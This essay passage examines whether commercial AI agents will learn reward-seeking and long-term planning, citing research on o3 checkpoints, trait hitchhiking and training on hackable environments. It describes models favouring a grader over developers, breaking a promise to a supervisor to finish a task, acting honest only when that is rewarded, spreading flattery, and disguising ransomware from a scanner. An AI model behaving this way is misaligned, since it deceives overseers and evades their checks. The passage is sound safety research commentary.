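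In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives an economic argument that agent AIs, which act for themselves, will win out over tool AIs, which only answer questions and leave the action to people. Branwen's reasons are that agents don't have to wait for human approval and that acting makes them better at learning. An agent can run experiments, collect the data it lacks and decide how to use its computing time. For example, a shop whose AI tests prices every hour would learn faster than a rival whose AI sends a manager a weekly report.

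Branwen's argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker where a single bad action does more harm than a delay would, which may be true of much of sales and management. The agents that ran real shops for Andon Labs had a lot of freedom and used it in ways that lost money.

Many profitable systems don't plan. A bandit algorithm, for example, tries several options, counts the results and shows the better ones more often. In its basic form, it assumes that what it shows now doesn't affect how customers respond later. Pinterest's rankings and Meta's ads also improved their metrics without a model that plans. As long as such methods stay profitable, companies have little reason to pay to train agents that plan long-term.

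Noise is another obstacle. Suppose one reply improves the final score by a fixed amount, and every step adds equal, independent random variation. The variance over 100 steps is 100 times the variance over one step, so by the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting the reply's effect takes 100 times as many attempts. This made the wholesaler's delayed profits hard to learn from, and replaying the same morning solved only part of the problem.

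*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the limits of current training, argues that a task needs to be "grindable" as well as checkable. Thousands of copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task, but Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents practicing the same checkout. Interactions with customers are even harder to repeat. Better simulators would reduce this obstacle, and so would the on-the-job learning that the essay predicts.

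Companies can also limit what a system can do. A sales agent that can quote only approved prices can't invent a discount, and one that can't edit the order database can't record imaginary sales. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent without such limits that is trained to earn money through a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A basic scanner would probably catch the ransomware, but if the developers then used the scanner's results as a training reward, a capable agent might learn to disguise the malicious code instead. Removing the agent's access to outgoing email would be safer, though the company would lose any honest sales the agent made by email.

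### Learning to pursue the score itself

Even if outcome metrics prove too noisy for long-term training, training on mathematics and programming, where scores are plentiful, could teach models a general habit of pursuing whatever gets scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run without safety training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

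The researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other set reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style they think the grader likes, they are following the grader rather than the developer. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

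Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | Broke its promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it predicted that honesty would be to its advantage. A company that tested it only under those conditions would have wrongly concluded that it was the more honest version overall.

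The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after RL on verifiable rewards. The different results could be due to the amount or kind of RL, or to something peculiar to o3.

The variety of training may matter as well as the amount. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 practice attempts. If they all use one task, a trick specific to that task can earn reward in every attempt. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, each such trick gets only 100 attempts, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still earn reward in all 100,000. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion by analyzing a toy mathematical model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers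 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test arguments like this one. The o3 study can't show whether variety matters, because it compared earlier and later versions from one run, not more and less varied training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also cautions that motivations such as reward-seeking are far from certain to arise, and that several others would score equally well.

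Training can also spread a habit that earns nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes simulations in which only the quality of an action earned reward, but a second trait tended to accompany quality. The second trait spread too, by an amount that the Price equation from evolutionary biology predicted closely:

change in the trait's share = Cov(success, trait) / average success

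Suppose 20% of a model's sales pitches flatter the customer. The flattering pitches succeed 30% of the time and the others 20%, but only because the flattering ones also happen to describe the product better. The average success rate is 22%. If the next version of the model imitates the successful pitches, 27% of its pitches (0.2 × 0.3 / 0.22) will flatter the customer, even though flattery caused none of the sales. So manipulation could spread even where it doesn't work, if it happens to accompany something that does. A trait can't spread this way if no attempt displays it, but language models are trained on text that contains plenty of flattery and business plans, so some of their attempts may display manipulation or long-term planning from the start.

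How much a model's learned score-chasing carries over to commercial work may depend on whether the model can tell it is being scored. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but when nothing suggested a grade, it refused harmful requests as reliably as the normal version. When the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, Anthropic could get it to do things it otherwise refused. A sales agent with a live revenue figure in its instructions might respond similarly, as might a vending agent told that only its bank balance matters. A company could check by running the same agent with and without the figure and comparing how often it lies.
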